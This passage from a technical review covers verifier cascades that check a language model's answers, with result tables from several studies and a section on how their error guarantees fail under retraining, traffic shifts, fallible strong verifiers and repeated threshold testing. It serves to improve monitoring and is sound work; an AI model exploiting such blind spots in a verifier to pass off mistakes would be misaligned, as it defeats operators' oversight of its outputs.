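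Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles, checking each digit the model proposed:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Selective checks, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

The saving was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where selective checking solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. In a separate test with targets of 15%, the plotted error rates settled near 15%. But the paper defines those rates as averages over all decisions, and the guarantee concerns only wrong answers, so the plot doesn't test the guarantee directly.

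*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several cheap verifiers. For each answer, the system picks one of them at random, favouring those that cost little and have agreed with the strong verifier. It combines that verifier's score with a measure of how many of the student's other answers to the same question agree. The guarantee limits β across all the verifiers together, again allowing for chance and without assumptions about the queries.

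The experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the student and two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, as the cheap verifiers. The target for β was 20%.

| Task | β, 1.5B verifier alone | β, 3B verifier alone | β, switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% |
| Logic puzzles | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% |
| Trivia | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| Algebra | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

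The single verifiers used Kiyani and colleagues' method and still missed the target on every task. Each task had only 200 to 600 problems, so the theory's allowance for chance was large and the misses don't contradict it. But they show that the guarantee may mean little for a short run.

On MATH, switching verifiers also raised accuracy from 69.8% with the better single verifier to 73.3%, and cut the cost of verification by 10%. These results reflect both the switching and the use of agreement between the student's answers, so they don't show how much each contributed.

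### What breaks a guarantee

The right threshold depends on the student's scores and mistakes, so a threshold set for one student is not valid for the next. Because retraining creates a new student every round, the operator has to label new answers and set the threshold again each time.

Methods that adjust continuously can adapt to a new student, but their guarantees apply to the average since they started. Suppose the verifier accepted 10% of the old student's 10,000 mistakes and then accepts 60% of the new student's first 1,000. The overall share of mistakes accepted, β, is 1,600/11,000, or 14.5%, so a 15% limit still holds even though the verifier is accepting most of the new student's mistakes. An operator should therefore restart the count with each new student and also monitor the recent error rate.

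Changes in traffic cause similar problems, since labelled questions from last year may be easier than today's queries. Even if the overall mix stays the same, a limit that holds on average isn't guaranteed to hold for any particular group of users. Dou and colleagues recommend calibrating separately for subgroups when the stakes are high. Trying one limit after another until the cascade passes also undermines the guarantee, because some will pass by luck. Sun and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover this.

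If the strong verifier that supplies the labels is fallible, the guarantee covers only the mistakes it recognises. Hajihashemi and Shen used GPT-4o as the source of truth on MATH and trivia, so their figures for those tasks measure disagreement with GPT-4o. Suppose a student makes 200 mistakes and the strong verifier would recognise 180 of them. A 15% limit allows the cascade to accept 27 of those 180. It places no limit on the other 20, so the true β could be as high as 47/200, or 23.5%. Collecting more labels from the same strong verifier wouldn't reveal the difference.

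### Auditing to retrain the student

An audit can also supply training examples that the corrective loop would never collect. Rajput and colleagues tested this in their simulation by checking a random 40% of queries against the truth and adding the hidden errors they found, correctly labeled, to the student's training data. Delivered error ended at 22%, compared with 25% without audits.

The paper attributes the small gain to most audits falling where the verifier already worked. But the verifier's blind region covered 70% of the inputs in this simulation, so most random audits should have fallen inside it.

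The student's limited ability to learn is a more likely explanation. Even a student trained on the right labels for every query had a raw error rate of 24.8%. If the verifier accepted about 82% of those errors, as it did at the end of the corrective loop, delivered error would be about 20%. Auditing 40% of queries therefore achieved more than half of the improvement that training could offer. Correcting the audited answers before delivery would have helped much more. It would have removed about 40% of the hidden errors and cut delivered error from 25% to 15% without any training.

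Measuring the delivered error takes far fewer labels than auditing for retraining. The simulated cascade received 600 queries per round, so auditing 40% of them for eight rounds took 1,920 labels. A single random sample of 400 would have measured a delivered error of 22% to within about four percentage points, and a sample of the same size would be enough for a cascade with millions of queries. Audits for retraining have to grow with traffic to cover the same share of queries.

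The operator can use the labels from a random audit first to measure the current student, and then use that student's errors as training examples for the next one. To measure the new student, the operator must draw a fresh sample, because the new student may have memorised the answers it was trained on.
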